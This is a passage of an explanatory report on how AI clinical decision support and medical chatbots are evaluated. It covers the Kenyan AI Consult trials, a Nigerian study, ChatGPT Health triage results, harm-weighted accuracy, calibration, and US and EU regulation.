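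Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult in early 2025. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians who read the notes of 5,666 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

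To get this result, Penda had to individually coach the clinicians who had the tool and show them how often they ignored red alerts compared with their colleagues. Before this, in the first month, they corrected only slightly more problems than clinicians without the tool.

The same study suggests that benchmarks that use a language model as the judge may overstate improvements. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 13%.

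*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

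After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit or rule out a modest one. The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group.

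Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, and the panel considered their decision to follow or ignore the advice justified in 28.4% of cases.

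*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Nigeria whose design helps to explain why better notes may not lead to healthier patients. At two clinics, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patients, treated them and later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. Because of an early software error, the ratings cover only 491 patients.

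Health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. The feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but they ordered more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections and didn't detect significantly more disease.

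All three studies have the same pattern:

| Study | Judged from the notes | Judged from the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | 3.8% still unwell, compared with 4.3%; not significant |
| Agweyu and colleagues | odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher | no significant difference in treatment failure |
| Abaluck and colleagues | revised plans rated better | little or no improvement |

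One explanation is that a language model can make a note more complete and consistent without adding anything the health worker failed to notice. Someone who reads only the note can't see what is missing, and full-text diagnosis benchmarks have the same limitation. Another explanation, which fits the Kenyan results, is that many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the diagnosis, so fewer errors make little difference within two weeks.

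The Nigerian results also cast doubt on the common assurance that a human will catch the model's mistakes. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

### What accuracy leaves out

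An accuracy score counts every mistake equally. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 50 of them need emergency care. In this invented example, a missed emergency counts as 50 units of harm and a needless trip to hospital as one:

| System | Missed emergencies | Needless alarms | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 90% | 2,060 |
| B | 5 | 95 | 90% | 345 |
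| Sends everyone to hospital | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

A and B are equally accurate, but A does six times as much harm as B and more harm than a program that sends everyone to hospital.

The ranking depends on the weights. If a missed emergency counted as 20 units, A would do less harm than the program that sends everyone to hospital (860 compared with 950). At 200 units, that program would do less harm than even B. But sending everyone to hospital would soon fill it and delay care for the real emergencies, which a fixed weight per needless alarm doesn't capture. Since nobody can settle the right weights for every setting, researchers should report missed emergencies and needless alarms separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

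ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI released to the public in January 2026, has made both kinds of mistake. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of the service. Chouayfati and colleagues cite this evaluation's 52% figure for underestimated emergencies. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the researchers collected 960 responses across 21 areas of medicine. The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions but underestimated less obvious ones, including a dangerous complication of diabetes and the early stages of respiratory failure.

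It also misjudged 35% of the non-urgent cases. When a scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high. In TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the researcher Isaac Kohane describes language models as "least safe at the clinical extremes". An average over all cases can hide poor performance at these extremes, because a model can do well on the many cases of moderate urgency.

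#### Calibration and referral

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When such a system gives patients a 5% probability of having a heart attack, about 5% of them are having one.

This matters most at low probabilities. With the weights in the table, sending a patient with an emergency risk of p to hospital does less expected harm than keeping them at home if

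50 × p > 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/51, or about 2%

A system that estimates the risk of an emergency at 1% when it is really 5% will keep people at home who should go to hospital. Top-1 accuracy can't reveal this error, because an emergency with a 5% probability would rarely rank first even with a correct estimate.

Calibration also helps a system recognise when to refer a patient. In the Boston study, AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong, so its growing confidence was a poor sign that the list was right. Most benchmarks give no credit for referrals, so developers who train for a high score have little reason to teach a system when to make one.

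#### Age, sex and language

An overall score can also hide poor results for a particular group. The evaluation of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect of race or gender on its advice, and Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of AI Consult depended on patients' age or sex. These findings are mildly reassuring, but a study can easily miss a difference in a small group. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan analysis were over 55. At a failure rate of 2%, about three of them would have had treatment failures, far too few to tell whether the tool helps or harms older people.

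There is even less evidence on language, because the Boston study excluded patients whose main language wasn't English and the ten-language comparison of rare-disease cases didn't use patients' own words.

### What regulators require

In the United States and the EU, the rules depend largely on what the maker intends the software to do, and neither requires a minimum benchmark score.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently check the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover diagnostic advice to patients.

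The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to classify the new type and must provide evidence that it is reasonably safe and effective. A company that offers its chatbot only for general health information can argue that the chatbot isn't a medical device, even if many people use it to diagnose themselves.

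The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. In all these classes, the maker needs a clinical evaluation and an assessment by an independent body before selling the software.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients. It postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, which include most diagnostic software. The rules for medical devices continue to apply in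 the meantime.

### The cost of waiting

Demanding strong evidence before using these systems also has a downside. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that healthcare could have prevented are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. For many patients, the alternative to an imperfect system is an overworked health worker with nobody to ask, and AI Consult costs four US cents per patient.

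Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri would have missed a child's condition without AI Consult. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case can't show how often this happens. The trial's best estimate is that AI Consult leads to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the best estimate applied to all of Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits, delaying its use by a year would mean about 1,800 avoidable failures. At the unfavourable end of the range, a year's use would cause about 365 additional failures.

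Trials are also slow compared with the technology. The Kenyan trial tested a model from 2024, enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published a year later. Anyone who insists on a completed trial of the current model will always be waiting. People are already asking chatbots about their health. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults did so at least once a month.

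This argument is strongest for tools like AI Consult, where care is scarce, a clinician makes the decision and a trial has found no sign of serious harm. It is much weaker for a chatbot that tells people at home whether they need an ambulance, because nobody is there to notice if it misses an emergency. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study who had no chatbot also judged urgency just as well as those who had one, so getting one later would have done them little harm.

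A health service can test a system while introducing it. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians first, so some patients could benefit immediately while the other clinicians provided a fair comparison. A health service that can't give everyone a new tool at once can do the same at little extra cost.
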